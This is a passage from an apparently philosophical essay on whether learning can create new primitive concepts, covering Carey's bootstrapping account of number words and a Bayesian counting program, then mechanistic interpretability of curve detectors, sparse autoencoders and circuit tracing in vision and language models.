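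The concept SEVEN shows that each position is partly right. A Pirahã baby would learn to count if she grew up in Boston, so by Rey's definition she possesses SEVEN, and she would still possess it as an adult who had stayed in the Amazon and never counted anything. We learn nothing from this about how her mind differs from that of someone who counts. But Rey is right that a child's failures can't settle the question of expressive power, which by definition ignores limits of memory and time. A two-year-old who hands over a fistful of toys when asked for seven may have all the concepts she needs to define SEVEN but never have combined them. To show a real gain in expressive power, Carey has to say which concepts a two-year-old can combine and show that no combination would give her SEVEN.

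### A program that builds a counting rule

Piantadosi and colleagues wrote a program that does put the pieces together. It starts with fifteen primitive operations, which they think children have by the time they begin learning what number words mean:

| What they work on | Primitives |
|---|---|
| Small sets | *singleton?*, *doubleton?*, *tripleton?* (does the set have exactly one, two or three members?) |
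| Any sets | *select* (pick one member), *set-difference* (take members away), *union*, *intersection* |
| Logic | *and*, *or*, *not*, *if* |
| The count list | *next*, *prev* (the word after or before), *equal-word?* |
| Recursion | *L* (apply the whole rule again to another set) |

Each hypothesis is a rule, written with these primitives, that takes a set and returns a number word or "undefined". The rule for a "two"-knower returns "one" if the set is a singleton, "two" if it is a doubleton, and otherwise "undefined". The program learns from examples that pair a set of one to ten things with a word, which is sometimes wrong. The words appear about as often as in adults' speech to young children, so "one" is by far the most common.

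The program ranks rules by Bayes' formula, so a rule's score depends on its prior probability and on how well it fits the examples. The prior favours short rules that reuse the same parts, and it penalises recursion, dividing a recursive rule's prior by about seventy billion in the main run. With that run's settings and ten number words, an example has probability 0.775 if the rule gives the right word, 0.1 if it gives "undefined" and 0.025 if it gives a wrong word. A rule that leaves "three" undefined therefore fits better than one that gives a wrong word instead.

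With few examples, the best rule covers only "one". As examples accumulate, it pays to add "two" and then "three", and after that a single recursive rule overtakes all the piecemeal ones:

$$L(S) = \begin{cases} \text{"one"} & \text{if } S \text{ has one member} \\ \text{next}\big(L(S \text{ with one member removed})\big) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Suppose the set is three spoons, $a$, $b$ and $c$. It isn't a singleton, so the rule removes $a$ and applies itself to $b$ and $c$. That isn't a singleton either, so it removes $b$ and applies itself to $c$ alone, which gives "one". The rule then works its way back out, moving one word along the list for each spoon it removed:

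$$L(\{a,b,c\}) = \text{next}(L(\{b,c\})) = \text{next}(\text{next}(L(\{c\}))) = \text{next}(\text{next}(\text{"one"})) = \text{next}(\text{"two"}) = \text{"three"}$$

The program goes through roughly the same stages as children, then learns the remaining number words all at once. The timing of that jump depends on the recursion penalty, which Piantadosi and colleagues chose. Without the penalty, the program makes the jump soon after learning "one", but the order of the stages stays the same over a very wide range of penalties.

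The counting rule can be defined as a combination of parts that were all there before the first example. Anyone who knows what *singleton?*, *next* and the other parts do, and how the rule arranges them, can work out which word it will give for any set. Piantadosi and colleagues also hold that novelty comes from combining old pieces in new ways, and Fodor never denied that this happens.

In fact the program could express "exactly seven" from the start, without using number words at all. Piantadosi and colleagues point out that *doubleton?* is redundant, because a set has two members if removing one leaves a singleton. The same trick works for seven. If $\text{rest}(S)$ is the set $S$ with one member removed, then

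$$\text{SEVEN}(S) = \text{singleton?}(\text{rest}(\text{rest}(\text{rest}(\text{rest}(\text{rest}(\text{rest}(S)))))))$$

A child who could freely combine SINGLETON with REMOVE ONE could already express SEVEN, even if she never did. So if the program is a reasonable model of a two-year-old, bootstrapping adds no expressive power.

Carey denies that the program is a fair picture of how children learn number, for three reasons. First, she thinks that a two-year-old has no symbol like DOUBLETON to put into a hypothesis. In *Concept Innateness, Concept Continuity, and Bootstrapping*, she explains that parallel individuation represents number only implicitly, through how it works, such as when it adds a symbol for a new object. Second, knowing what "one", "two" and "three" mean doesn't help the program find the recursive rule, which in principle it could find first. In bootstrapping, the child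 can make the inference only because she has lined up the first few meanings with the count list. Third, the program starts with just the fifteen primitives that are useful for the task. A real child has hundreds of other concepts and no way of knowing which are relevant, and if the program had to include them, the number of possible combinations would explode.

The case of Alex the parrot supports Carey's view. Piantadosi and colleagues' program needs a count list and examples of sets labeled with the right number words, and Alex worked out "seven" and "eight" without either. They also acknowledge that the program would never learn the general counting rule if it were given only the first three number words, because a "three"-knower's rule would explain all of its data. On Carey's account, a child might still learn the general rule, but they note that the obvious experiment to test this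 would mean depriving children of larger numbers.

Carey overreaches when she calls it unrealistic for a child to consider the program's 11,000 hypotheses. Piantadosi and colleagues kept about that many high-scoring rules to calculate probabilities, and they say the search isn't meant to show how children find the answer. More importantly, two of Carey's three reasons concern only how a child arrives at a concept. A child who reaches SEVEN by analogy, without ever considering a thousand alternatives, might still have been able to define it from concepts she already had. Only the claim that toddlers have no symbols like DOUBLETON bears on whether the child could define it, and that claim depends on what else is in a toddler's mind.

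Das, Cheyette and colleagues have since built on programs of this kind in a draft paper that tries to explain how once inexpressible thoughts become available. They say that a computational account answering the deepest Fodorian objections has remained hard to find.

### Why "six" doesn't mean one

A child who knows "one" to "four" has seen three steps from one word to the next, each matching the addition of one object. That pattern fits the ordinary numbers, but it also fits a system that starts again after "five", so that "six" means one object and "seven" means two. Some children believe something like this about very large numbers. Piantadosi and colleagues recount a conversation in which a child insists that the numbers stop at "million and ninety-nine" and then go back to zero. When the experimenter suggests a million one hundred, the child wishes there were such a number but says there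 isn't.

The psychologist Lance Rips and two colleagues (2006) use these deviant systems to argue against Carey. They argue that the child must already understand "next number" in a way that rules out circling back to reach the ordinary numbers, and that anyone who understands it that way doesn't need the bootstrap. They also argue that a child must be able to represent "collections with one more than $n$ things" for any $n$ even to consider Carey's rule, which they think takes something equivalent to the natural numbers.

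Rips and colleagues suggest that people acquire general principles of arithmetic directly, along the lines of Peano's axioms, which include the principles that every number has a successor and that no two numbers share one. In *Math Schemata and the Origins of Number Representations*, Carey (2008) complains that they "wildly misconstrue" her proposal. She replies that her account is closer to a worked-out version of their idea than to the one they attack, because she never meant simple counting and the early number systems to be all that the child brings to the task.

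The counting program can express deviant number systems, such as one that starts again after "five". It does this by adding a condition to the ordinary rule, so that the answer is "one" if the set with one member removed gives "five". When Piantadosi and colleagues gave it examples that followed this deviant rule, it learned the rule. Given ordinary examples, it ranks the ordinary rule higher, because that rule is shorter and fits the larger sets. But a rule's length depends on the program's primitives. Piantadosi and colleagues accept that if young children could work out remainders as easily as they pick a toy from a pile, the program would need a primitive for that, and its predictions would change substantially.

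The philosopher Nelson Goodman made this problem famous with the word "grue", which applies to things that are green until some future date and blue after it. Every emerald seen so far fits both "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue". Someone who had grown up with "grue" and its counterpart "bleen" would find "green" as awkward to define as we find "grue". Rey uses the example to argue that evidence alone can never lead a child to the right rule, since infinitely many rules fit the few cases she has seen. Something has to select among them, and Rey thinks this requires hypotheses the child can already express.

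Carey wants to explain why the child and Alex don't go wrong when they make their leaps, rather than to justify the leaps. She thinks they succeed because they have so little material to work with. The child matches one short list of words to one short series of sets, step by step, rather than searching through every rule that fits. Grammar also narrows the possibilities. By the time the child learns number words, she can tell from how people use them that they behave like "some" and "all", so she doesn't take "five" to name a particular group of toys. People can think about KANGADILE (a kangaroo until 2040 and a crocodile afterwards), but they don't have to rule it out before learning KANGAROO.

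This seems a good explanation of how children avoid deviant rules, but it works only if a bias in how the child learns can steer her toward "one more" without her having to represent the alternatives or the rule itself. The bunting has such a bias, which leads it to settle on the centre of rotation without having the concept of rotation.

In *Bootstrapping of integer concepts*, Pantsar (2021) thinks the problem is more serious for numbers than for emeralds. The approximate number system spaces quantities by ratio, so a child who relied on it could naturally arrive at a deviant sequence. Pantsar's solution is cultural. Adults play counting games with children, and those games proceed in steps of one.

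### Whether the leap assumes its own result

According to Pantsar, the philosopher Jacob Beck argued in 2017 that deviant rules are a problem for every theory of inductive learning and so can't count against Carey in particular. Beck took the charge of circularity more seriously. Carey says children notice that each number is "one greater than" the last. Rey objects that nobody can notice this without already having the idea of "one greater than", which is the successor relation that bootstrapping was supposed to explain.

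Beck's defence relies on a comparison with logic. A person who believes "if it rains, the match is off" and "it's raining" concludes that the match is off, without needing a further belief that such conclusions follow. If they needed one, they would need another belief to apply it, and so on without end. At some point the mind must simply work in a certain way. Beck calls these ways of working computational constraints, and thinks that parallel individuation has them. An infant's object symbols stand for objects, and the infant compares two sets by pairing off the symbols, but no symbol represents the fact that the sets match one to one. When the child later learns "one" to "four", these constraints give the words some of their meaning. The counting game adds to that meaning, since people regularly say "three" when they finish counting three things. By the time the child makes the leap, she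 has four meaningful words, each differing from the next by one individual, and she didn't need a general concept of succession to get them.

Carey gives much the same reply to Rey. To notice how sets of two and three differ, the child only has to be able to take two things away from three and see that one is left. The rule she then guesses is only about counting and goes no further than her list, whereas the successor function goes on forever. Carey also agrees with Rey that an analogy can't create the two structures it compares, but she says the child builds both during the long period before the leap.

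This answers the simple charge of circularity but creates a new difficulty. If the child can think about counting, and about finishing on the word "seven", then she can think SET WHOSE COUNT FINISHES ON "SEVEN", which looks very much like a definition of SEVEN in terms of concepts she already has. Carey answers that the meaning of "seven" is largely implicit in the child's counting. The child carries out the procedure without having a description of it to put into a definition. But then it is hard to see how she could frame a hypothesis about counting, and if she doesn't, Fodor can say that her new concept came from a brute-causal process. The philosopher Nicholas Shea accepts something close to this, and Carey herself allows that some of the steps are mere association, such as connecting "three" in the list with "three" for a set.

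The psychologist Elizabeth Spelke doubts that children need bootstrapping at all. Her alternative is the second option in the title *Quinian bootstrapping or Fodorian combination?* (Spelke, 2011). In later work, she proposes that number concepts come from a productive combination of innate systems that don't themselves change as the child grows, and that language makes this combination possible. A child who can combine a representation of a set with a representation of quantity would need no new primitives.

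Even if Spelke is right, it doesn't follow that Fodor is. A system's expressive power depends on both its primitives and the ways it can combine them. If an infant's systems for objects and for approximate quantity can't exchange information until learning a language connects them, then learning the language lets the child express contents she couldn't express before, without giving her a new primitive. To avoid this conclusion, a nativist would have to say that the ability to combine the two systems was there all along and only needed words to bring it out.

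### What logic a child starts with

Carey's case rests in the end on a question that nobody has answered. Logicians can define the whole numbers in several ways, and some of the definitions use no numerical concepts. "There are exactly two toys", for example, needs only SOME, ALL, SAME and the connectives. If $Tx$ means that $x$ is a toy, it becomes

$$\exists x\,\exists y\,\big(Tx \wedge Ty \wedge x \neq y \wedge \forall z\,(Tz \rightarrow (z = x \vee z = y))\big)$$

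In words, "there are exactly two toys" means that there is a toy $x$ and a different toy $y$, and every toy is one or the other. The version for seven has eight variables and needs 21 clauses just to specify that the seven toys are all different. No toddler could keep that in mind, but memory limits don't affect expressive power. If a two-year-old has these logical concepts and can combine them freely, they are already enough to express "there are exactly seven toys".

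Carey recognizes the danger that bootstrapping might only recombine old primitives. She notes that arithmetic can't be expressed in propositional logic, which is all the imaginary child in Fodor's 1975 argument had. If one accepts the logician Gottlob Frege's proof, arithmetic can be expressed in a logic with quantifiers plus the principle that sets have the same number when their members match one to one. Infants can match small sets this way, but Carey thinks children don't grasp the principle until after they learn to count. The four-year-olds who failed the test with shared sweets seem to support her.

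Carey doesn't claim to know what logic children start with. *The Origin of Concepts*, her 2009 book on the theory, didn't examine the question, and by 2014 her laboratory had been working on it for four years and expected to need another ten. She guesses that infants' logic is mostly implicit, and that children must bootstrap some logical concepts before they can define anything with them. If so, she says, her claim that expressive power increases still stands. But if infants turn out to have enough logic to express arithmetic, she "would certainly back away" from the claim about number. She would then describe her work as a study of how arithmetic becomes manifest, which is how Rey already describes it.

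Carey points out that mathematicians constructed the integers from logic only after two thousand years of work on formal logic. This is good evidence that children don't acquire numbers by constructing them from logic, but weak evidence that they couldn't, because people can fail for a long time to find a definition that their concepts allow. So far, the experiments support her account of what children become able to think much better than they support her claim about what children could not express before.

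### Criteria for a new primitive

Rey suspects that the dispute over innateness distracts from a doctrine Carey and Fodor share, that concepts expressed by single words have no parts. To determine whether a system has gained a primitive, we need a way to tell when a representation has parts that define it. The arguments about SEVEN suggest five conditions, each of which can be applied to a neural network.

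1. **The representation is new.** Before learning, the system had nothing in working order with that content. The mere potential to develop it doesn't count, since that is possession in Rey's empty sense. In a network, one can check whether any unit or direction responded to the property before training.

2. **Earlier representations don't define it.** It isn't a definable combination of what the system had before, using ways of combining that the system had before. The timing matters. Carey points out that a chemist might define gold as the element with atomic number 79, but nobody learns GOLD by starting from ELEMENT and ATOMIC NUMBER. In a network, one can ask whether the contents of the earlier features and the way the weights combine them are enough to settle what a later feature represents.

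3. **It can outlast changes in what supports it.** Margolis and Laurence (2011), in *Beyond the building blocks model*, argue that a concept can be primitive even though it has a rich role in a person's thinking, so long as no part of the role is true by definition and any part could turn out to be wrong. Someone might form a concept of an unfamiliar ritual, attach facts to it one by one, and later discover that several of them were false, without losing the concept. In a network, one can change the inputs to a feature and see whether it can go on representing the same property.

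4. **The system uses it as a unit.** Primitives are what a system builds other thoughts from. In a network, later computations should depend on the feature itself and not merely on the earlier features that happen to accompany it.

5. **The system learned it.** The experience that produced it carried information about what it represents. This is Carey's test for learning, not Fodor's stricter one.

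The program's counting rule fails the second condition. KANGAROO does well on all five, if one accepts Carey's test for learning. SEVEN is less certain. It is new and the child learns it, but whether it meets the second condition depends on the logic she started with. It is also unclear whether SEVEN meets the third condition. If a three-year-old's only list left out "six", her "seven" would presumably mean six, which suggests that the list fixes the word's meaning. But an adult can lose the English number words, count in French or on their fingers, and still think about seven things. SEVEN may therefore become a primitive some time after the child first learns to count to seven.

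A system can meet all five conditions without gaining expressive power. If some clumsy combination of its old representations already applied to exactly the same things, the new primitive would make those things easier to think about but wouldn't let the system express anything new. So showing that a curve detector is a primitive wouldn't show that training increased the network's expressive power.

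## How trained networks build features from simpler features

To judge whether a curve detector has parts that define it, we need to know how the network computes it. The best-understood curve detectors are in InceptionV1, a network that Google researchers introduced in 2014 and trained to sort photographs into categories. These categories include about a hundred breeds of dog, but not "curve". A few years later, Chris Olah's team at OpenAI began examining the network's individual units and the weights between them.

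*Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) makes three claims based on this work, and calls all three speculative: that networks consist of features people can understand, that the weights connecting these features form circuits people can read as algorithms, and that similar features and circuits form in different networks. The features it describes are often single units, but it also allows a feature to be a direction that combines several units.

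### From pixels to curves

InceptionV1 is a convolutional network. Each unit takes input from a small patch of the layer below, and the network applies the same weights at every position, so one set of weights can detect a curve anywhere in the picture. The full curve detectors are in the fifth layer the team studied.

| Layer | Typical features | How the weights produce them |
|---|---|---|
| First | Edges at one angle; contrasts between colours | Positive weights for pixels on one side of a line, negative weights on the other |
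| Second | Edges at one angle, whichever side is darker | Add up first-layer edge filters, including pairs whose weights are opposites |
| Third | Short lines, corners, tiny curves | Positive weights for edges in particular places |
| Fourth | Early curves, small circles, triangles | Arrange lines and tiny curves |
| Fifth | Full curves, spirals, boundaries of objects | Arrange early curves, lines and other cues |

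The edge filters in the first layer are called Gabor filters. If a filter has positive weights on the left and negative weights on the right, a patch that is bright on the left and dark on the right gives a large total, while an evenly lit patch gives a total near zero because the weights cancel. A unit in the second layer combines this filter with its mirror image, so it responds to a vertical edge whichever side is brighter.

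Ten units in the fifth layer detect curves with a radius of about 60 pixels, each at a different angle. They get most of their input from line detectors and less developed, early curve detectors in the fourth layer. Olah and colleagues looked at the weights from an early curve detector to a full one at the same angle. These weights form a five-by-five grid covering nearby positions, and the large positive ones lie along an arc in the shape of the curve that the later unit detects. The later unit therefore receives positive input from each point on the arc where the early detector has found a piece of curve running in the right direction. The weights from early detectors for curves that bend the opposite way are negative at every point on the arc.

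A small invented example shows why both kinds of weight matter. Suppose a unit detects arches, and reads three patches side by side. In each patch, separate edge detectors respond to rising, level and falling edges. If $e_{p,o}$ is the activation of the detector for direction $o$ in patch $p$, the arch unit computes

$$a = \max\Big(0,\ \sum_{p,o} w_{p,o}\,e_{p,o} + b\Big)$$

An arch has a rising edge on the left, a level edge in the middle and a falling edge on the right, so these three edges each have a weight of $+1$. A falling edge on the left or a rising edge on the right conflicts with an arch, so each has a weight of $-1$. The other weights are zero, and $b = -1.5$.

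| Invented pattern | Edges present (left; middle; right) | Weighted sum | Sum plus $b$ | Activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arch | rising; level; falling | $1+1+1=3$ | $1.5$ | 1.5 |
| Arch with its right side flattened | rising; level; level | $1+1+0=2$ | $0.5$ | 0.5 |
| Straight level line | level; level; level | $0+1+0=1$ | $-0.5$ | 0 |
| Bowl | falling; level; rising | $-1+1-1=-1$ | $-2.5$ | 0 |
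| Cross-hatching | all three directions in every patch | $0+1+0=1$ | $-0.5$ | 0 |

Without the negative weights, the unit would respond as strongly to cross-hatching as to an arch, because cross-hatching contains all the edges of an arch.

The real unit has far more inputs than this, and many of its small weights have no known role. The published weight pictures are also slightly simplified, because they show the product of two successive steps and omit the threshold between them.

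Other circuits combine features as alternatives. InceptionV1 detects left-facing and right-facing dog heads through separate pathways, which span several layers and suppress each other. A later unit receives positive input from both, so it responds to a dog's head facing either way. Olah and colleagues call this a union over cases, and it resembles the OR in SMALL OR RED.

### Testing the curve detectors

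A unit that responds to pictures of curves might be responding to something that often accompanies them, such as clocks. In one of several tests for this, the team used a program that started with random noise and repeatedly changed the pixels to make the unit respond more strongly. The result was always a picture of a curve, even when the program also rewarded variety. Since the program adds only what strengthens the response, this shows that curves cause it.

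To test one of the ten units on ordinary photographs, a member of the team sorted more than 800 pictures by hand without seeing how strongly the unit had responded to each. His categories were curves at the unit's own angle, imperfect curves, curves at the wrong angle, and pictures with no curve. The unit responded most strongly to curves at its own angle. It was inactive for most pictures, and its most negative totals came from curves more than 45 degrees away from that angle.

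Weak responses are harder to interpret. The unit responds weakly much more often than strongly, and many of the pictures that produce weak responses seemed to contain no curve. When the team weighted each response by its strength and frequency, good and imperfect curves accounted for only 55% of the total. The researchers attribute much of the rest to labelling mistakes, since closer inspection often revealed a faint curve the labeller had missed. This is plausible, but the evidence is still better for the unit's strong responses than for its weak ones.

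Using drawings, the team could vary one property at a time. They drew curves with different angles and radii, and the best ones produced responses up to 24 standard deviations above the average for photographs. Changing the colour or filling in the shape made little difference. Two straight lines meeting at an angle produced a weaker response, which grew as the researchers rounded off the corner. When they rotated a picture that activated one curve detector, that detector's response gradually faded and the response of the detector for the next angle grew. One weakness was that barely visible changes in angle or radius sometimes shifted a detector's response by several standard deviations.

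The curve detectors supply input to units in the next layer for circles, spirals and curved surfaces, with weights that match each curve's position in the larger shape. This is some evidence that later computations depend on the curve detectors themselves, although the units for these larger shapes also receive other input.

### Curve detectors with hand-set weights

The most demanding test was to build curve detectors without any training. In his talk *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs*, Olah describes a short Python program that set the weights of hundreds of units across five layers, from edge filters to curve detectors. According to Rohin Shah's summary in the Alignment Newsletter, the network had about 50,000 parameters (adjustable numbers), and its builder chose them without looking at the weights in InceptionV1. Each shape detector had positive weights along the path of its shape,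 and the program could rotate one design to make detectors for other angles.

In *Curve Circuits*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) gave the artificial and trained detectors the same drawings. The artificial detectors approximately reproduced the trained ones' responses across a range of angles and radii. Shah notes, however, that unlike the trained detectors, they couldn't handle variations in colour and texture.

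This result shows that the arrangement the researchers found in the weights is enough to detect curves in simple drawings. If their account of the 50,000 weights had no basis in the weights themselves, a network built from it would probably not have worked. But the result doesn't show that the trained units work only in this way. Their tolerance for colour and texture, which the hand-built version lacks, must depend on weights that it left out or set differently. The result also doesn't settle whether a curve detector's parts define it, since the instructions for building a detector need not be what the detector represents.

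### A feature that nobody on the team expected

Curves are an obvious thing for a vision system to detect, and animal brains have neurons for them, so researchers who expect to find curve detectors can more easily mistake other units for them. The team was more surprised by fifteen units in the fourth layer that respond to fine detail on one side and smooth or blurred areas on the other, such as the feathers on a hummingbird's head against an out-of-focus background. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* (2021) describes these units and how the network builds them.

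Most of a detector's strong weights connect it to two groups of units in the layer below. One group responds to fine texture at any angle, and the other responds to coarse or smooth areas. A detector for fine detail on the left has positive weights for the fine-texture group on the left and negative weights for it on the right. Its weights for the smooth group have the opposite signs. The other detectors use rotated versions of this arrangement, and together they cover the full circle of angles. The orientation therefore comes from how the detector combines its inputs, whereas a curve detector's inputs are already oriented.

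High-low frequency detectors are useful for finding where one object ends and another begins. Of the twenty units in the next layer most strongly connected to them, eight help to detect boundaries, usually regardless of which side has the finer detail. But the detectors also respond to changes within a single object, such as where brushed metal meets a shiny screen on a music player. The boundary units also draw on other cues, such as edges and changes of colour.

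Olah's team hadn't predicted the feature, but Entezari and Bair (2019) had already reported similar units, which respond to boundaries between sharp and blurred areas, and suggested that the brain's visual cortex could contain them too. Ding, Tran and colleagues (2026) have since reported evidence from mice in *Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields*. They recorded the activity of thousands of neurons and trained a network to predict how each would respond to a picture. They then used the network to generate very different pictures that should all excite the same neuron, and confirmed the predictions in the mice.

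Many of these neurons respond to a fixed pattern in one part of their receptive field and to almost any piece of a particular texture in the other. About three-quarters of the neurons Ding and colleagues analysed favoured finer detail in the texture part. The researchers point out the close parallel with the artificial detectors, though the fixed pattern has no exact counterpart in InceptionV1.

The artificial detectors also seem to form in other networks. Olah's team found high-low frequency detectors in AlexNet, InceptionV4 and a version of ResNet, always about a third of the way through the network, and curve detectors in four architectures. In 2020 the team called its evidence that such features recur across networks anecdotal. The mouse results make it less likely that the detectors are an accident of one network, but they don't show that the same circuits produce them in mice and in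 artificial networks.

### Features spread across many units

Many units in InceptionV1 are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several seemingly unrelated things. One responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cats' legs, and Olah and colleagues could find nothing that these have in common. Polysemantic units seem to arise because a network can represent more features than it has units if it spreads each feature over many units. For example, one of InceptionV1's middle layers has a fairly clean car detector, which looks for windows above and wheels below, but the next layer spreads the car feature over several units that mainly detect dogs. The team calls this superposition. It causes little confusion as long as cars and dogs rarely appear in the same place.

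To recover features from these mixtures, researchers use dictionary learning, most often with a small separate network called a sparse autoencoder. It learns to rewrite the list of activations in a layer, $x$, as

$$x \approx b + \sum_i f_i(x)\,d_i$$

Here $b$ is a constant list of numbers, each $d_i$ is a direction in the layer's activations, and $f_i(x)$ is how strongly that direction is present for a given picture. There are usually more directions than units, but the training penalises the autoencoder for using many at once. It therefore has to learn a set of directions from which a few are enough to describe each picture. Training the autoencoder doesn't change InceptionV1.

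Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, applied this method to the layers that Olah's team had studied. The ten curve units leave gaps between some of their angles, and Gorton found directions that respond to curves in several of those gaps. Some units respond to curves at two very different angles, which had puzzled the original team. The autoencoder split one of these units mainly into two single-curve features and a double-curve feature. When Gorton trained autoencoders with a stronger penalty, the double-curve feature weakened and the single-curve features strengthened, which suggests that the double-curve feature was at least partly a failure of the method. Gorton presents this as a very early report based on examples, and doesn't measure how often units split this cleanly.

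*Structuring Sparsity* (Fel, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) questions whether separate curve features are the right description. It argues that an ordinary sparse autoencoder splits anything that varies continuously into separate features, because it can only represent a feature as a single direction. A curve can have any angle, so the autoencoder needs one feature for each small range of angles. Fel and colleagues instead let a feature occupy a block of several directions. The size of the activation in the block indicates whether a curve is present, and the position within the block indicates the curve's angle.

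A single block of this kind covered every angle in InceptionV1. Fel and colleagues gave the block sixteen dimensions and drew curves at each angle $\theta$. Three repeating patterns accounted for 89% of the variation in the block's contribution:

$$m(\theta) \approx m_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{3}\big(u_k\cos k\theta + v_k\sin k\theta\big)$$

The vectors $m_0$, $u_k$ and $v_k$ are fixed. The $k=1$ pattern distinguishes all directions and accounts for 59% of the variation. The $k=2$ pattern is the same for curves that face opposite ways, which may explain why some curve units in earlier layers also respond faintly to a curve rotated 180 degrees.

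On artificial data whose true features were known, the block methods recovered 93 to 97% of the variation in each feature, compared with about 53% for an ordinary autoencoder. But Fel and colleagues generated these data using their method's assumption, so the comparison is little evidence of how often real networks satisfy it. The curve result is more persuasive because earlier work had already shown that the ten units form a single family.

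If Fel and colleagues are right, each of the ten units captures part of a single continuous representation of curve angle. The circuits that Olah's team found are still there, and the hand-set detectors still work, but the candidate for a new primitive would be the whole representation rather than each unit.

### Intermediate steps in a language model

Researchers have also used dictionary methods to trace circuits in language models, which predict the next piece of a text. The best-known examples come from *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, a study of the 2024 model Claude 3.5 Haiku by Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic (2025). They trained a substitute for part of the model, built from features that are easier to interpret, and used it to trace which features influenced which others as the model answered a particular question. They then tested their findings by altering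 activations in the original model.

When the researchers asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model answered Austin. The mention of Dallas activated features related to Texas, which combined with features for naming a capital to favour "Austin". To check that the intermediate step mattered, the researchers replaced the activations for Texas with those for California, and the model answered Sacramento. The model had apparently used the state to work out the answer, rather than merely memorising that Dallas goes with Austin. But the trace also contained a more direct connection from Dallas to Austin, so the two-step route was not the only influence on the answer.

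The model added 36 and 59 by two routes at once. One estimated the sum's approximate size. The other used a feature that responds when a number ending in 6 is added to a number ending in 9, and this feature supported answers ending in 5. Together the two routes gave 95. The feature for 6 and 9 was also active in some texts that required the same addition without stating the problem, such as a reference list where the model had to predict a journal's year from its volume number. The feature therefore seems to represent something more general than a single entry in an addition table.

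These examples involve two kinds of building. Training adjusted the weights over an enormous number of steps until the model had features for Texas and for pairs of final digits. Answering a question takes a single run and changes none of those weights. The model only activates features it already has, and the connections between them lead from Dallas to Texas to Austin. Even if nobody had asked the question before, Fodor could describe the answer as a new combination of old materials. That description may not fit the features themselves, because the model had no working feature for Texas before training.

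The relation between Dallas and Texas also differs from the relation between an edge and a curve. An arc consists of short edges in a certain arrangement, whereas the Dallas feature activates the Texas feature because the model has learned a fact that connects the two. An arrow in a circuit diagram can therefore stand for a shape's parts, for evidence, or for an association, and the strength of the connection doesn't show which.

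The Anthropic team's tracing method has serious limits. It gave satisfying explanations for only about a quarter of the prompts the researchers tried, and the published examples come from those successes. It also relies on a researcher to decide which features to group under a label such as "Texas".

### Doubts about concepts in single units

The philosopher Freiesleben (2023), in *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*, thinks researchers have been too quick to conclude that networks contain concepts. He proposes that a part of a network represents a concept only if it is active when the concept applies and removing or changing it affects how the network uses the concept. Much of the evidence meets the first requirement weakly and does not address the second.

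Freiesleben is especially critical of pictures generated to excite a unit. These pictures vary with the settings of the program that makes them, and people tend to see familiar things in ambiguous images. He also examines a project by David Bau and colleagues that compared the regions activating a unit with regions people had labelled, for example as an airplane. They measured agreement by dividing the area the two regions share by the total area they cover. The best examples reached only about 30%, and Bau and colleagues counted a unit as a detector if it reached 4%. One network had 37 units for airplanes. In follow-up work, removing units lowered performance on the relevant category by about 8% on average, and by 50% in one extreme case.

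These figures are good reason to distrust a label that rests on one picture or a small overlap. They matter less for the curve detectors, which passed several independent tests and whose design worked when someone built it by hand. There is also some evidence for Freiesleben's second requirement. In Olah's talk, removing a unit for right-facing heads and necks made the network misclassify animals facing right. The swap from Texas to California changed the model's answer as the label predicted, but the researchers had to change a group of features rather than a single unit.

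Freiesleben also cites experiments in which training discouraged units from specialising in particular categories, and the network's performance sometimes improved. This counts against the idea that a network needs an airplane unit to recognise airplanes. It has less bearing on curve detectors, which respond to curves in clocks, cups and wheels and so aren't specialised for any category.

Much of the disagreement is about where networks store concepts, since Freiesleben accepts that networks may learn some human concepts and store them across many units. Olah and colleagues already allowed features to be directions, and since the arrival of dictionary learning, researchers have usually studied directions. The later evidence on single units mostly favours Freiesleben. Even the curve units, which were the best case for the opposite view, have gaps that only combinations of units fill. But a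 feature spread over many units can still have a role we can describe and a circuit that produces it.

The progression from edges to lines to curves is a simplification too. InceptionV1 has curve detectors in four successive layers, which means that many parts of a curve detector are themselves curve detectors. The fifth layer mixes simple colour detectors, early head detectors and units that nobody could describe neatly. In the sixth, one unit that seems to detect upward-facing curves turns out to respond to the tops of cups and pans. *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders* (2025) gives more examples of features spread over more than one layer. Olah estimated in 2020 that his team understood about 3,000 of the network's roughly 10,000 units well, including a much larger share of the early layers than of the later ones.

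Olah's team could reply that an explanation may leave out small influences and still identify the main ones. They have a strong case for curves, because the simplified design produced working detectors. But those detectors failed on colours and textures that the trained ones handle, so "edges arranged along an arc" describes only part of what goes into a trained curve detector.

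## Whether a composed feature is defined by its parts

InceptionV1 builds its curve detectors from edge detectors, but "builds from" can describe three relations. Earlier features *compute* a later one if its activation is a mathematical function of theirs. They *compose* it if their contents, and the way the network combines them, determine what it represents, as SMALL and RED determine the content of SMALL OR RED. They *sustain* it if they belong to what philosophers call a sustaining mechanism, which connects it to the thing it represents without being part of its meaning. For example, someone might recognise a neighbour by her red coat, but their concept of the neighbour doesn't mean "the person in the red coat". A curve detector would be definable as a combination of edge detectors only if they compose it.

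Being computed from earlier features doesn't make a feature defined by them, because every unit in a network except the inputs is computed from earlier activations. This was true of InceptionV1 even before training, when its weights were random and its units represented nothing anyone could name. The same presumably goes for people. When someone sees a dog and thinks about dogs, the thought depends in a very complicated way on the activity of cells in the retina. If that dependence were enough for a definition, most of the concepts that Fodor considers primitive would be defined by the activity of retinal cells.

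A unit's activation formula can also be a misleading guide to what the unit represents. The invented arch detector fires whenever the edges that suit an arch outnumber the edges that conflict with one by at least two, so it fires for an arch with its right side flattened. That response is a mistake if the unit represents arches, but correct if it represents exactly the condition in the formula. The formula only specifies when the unit fires, and because units can fire in error, it doesn't determine what belongs to a category, as a definition would.

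One way to tell composing from sustaining is to replace a part. If ROUND replaces RED in SMALL OR RED, the result is a different concept. But if the neighbour buys a blue coat, or people learn to recognise her by her voice, their concept of her stays the same. The philosopher Stephen Laurence similarly argued at the Cognitive Science Society symposium in 2005 that different people could have quite different mechanisms connecting them to dogs and still all have the concept DOG.

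### Curves, dogs and John

Edges do seem to compose a curve detector. Take an arc of a circle with radius $r$. At angle $t$ around the centre, the arc passes through the point

$$(r\cos t,\ r\sin t)$$

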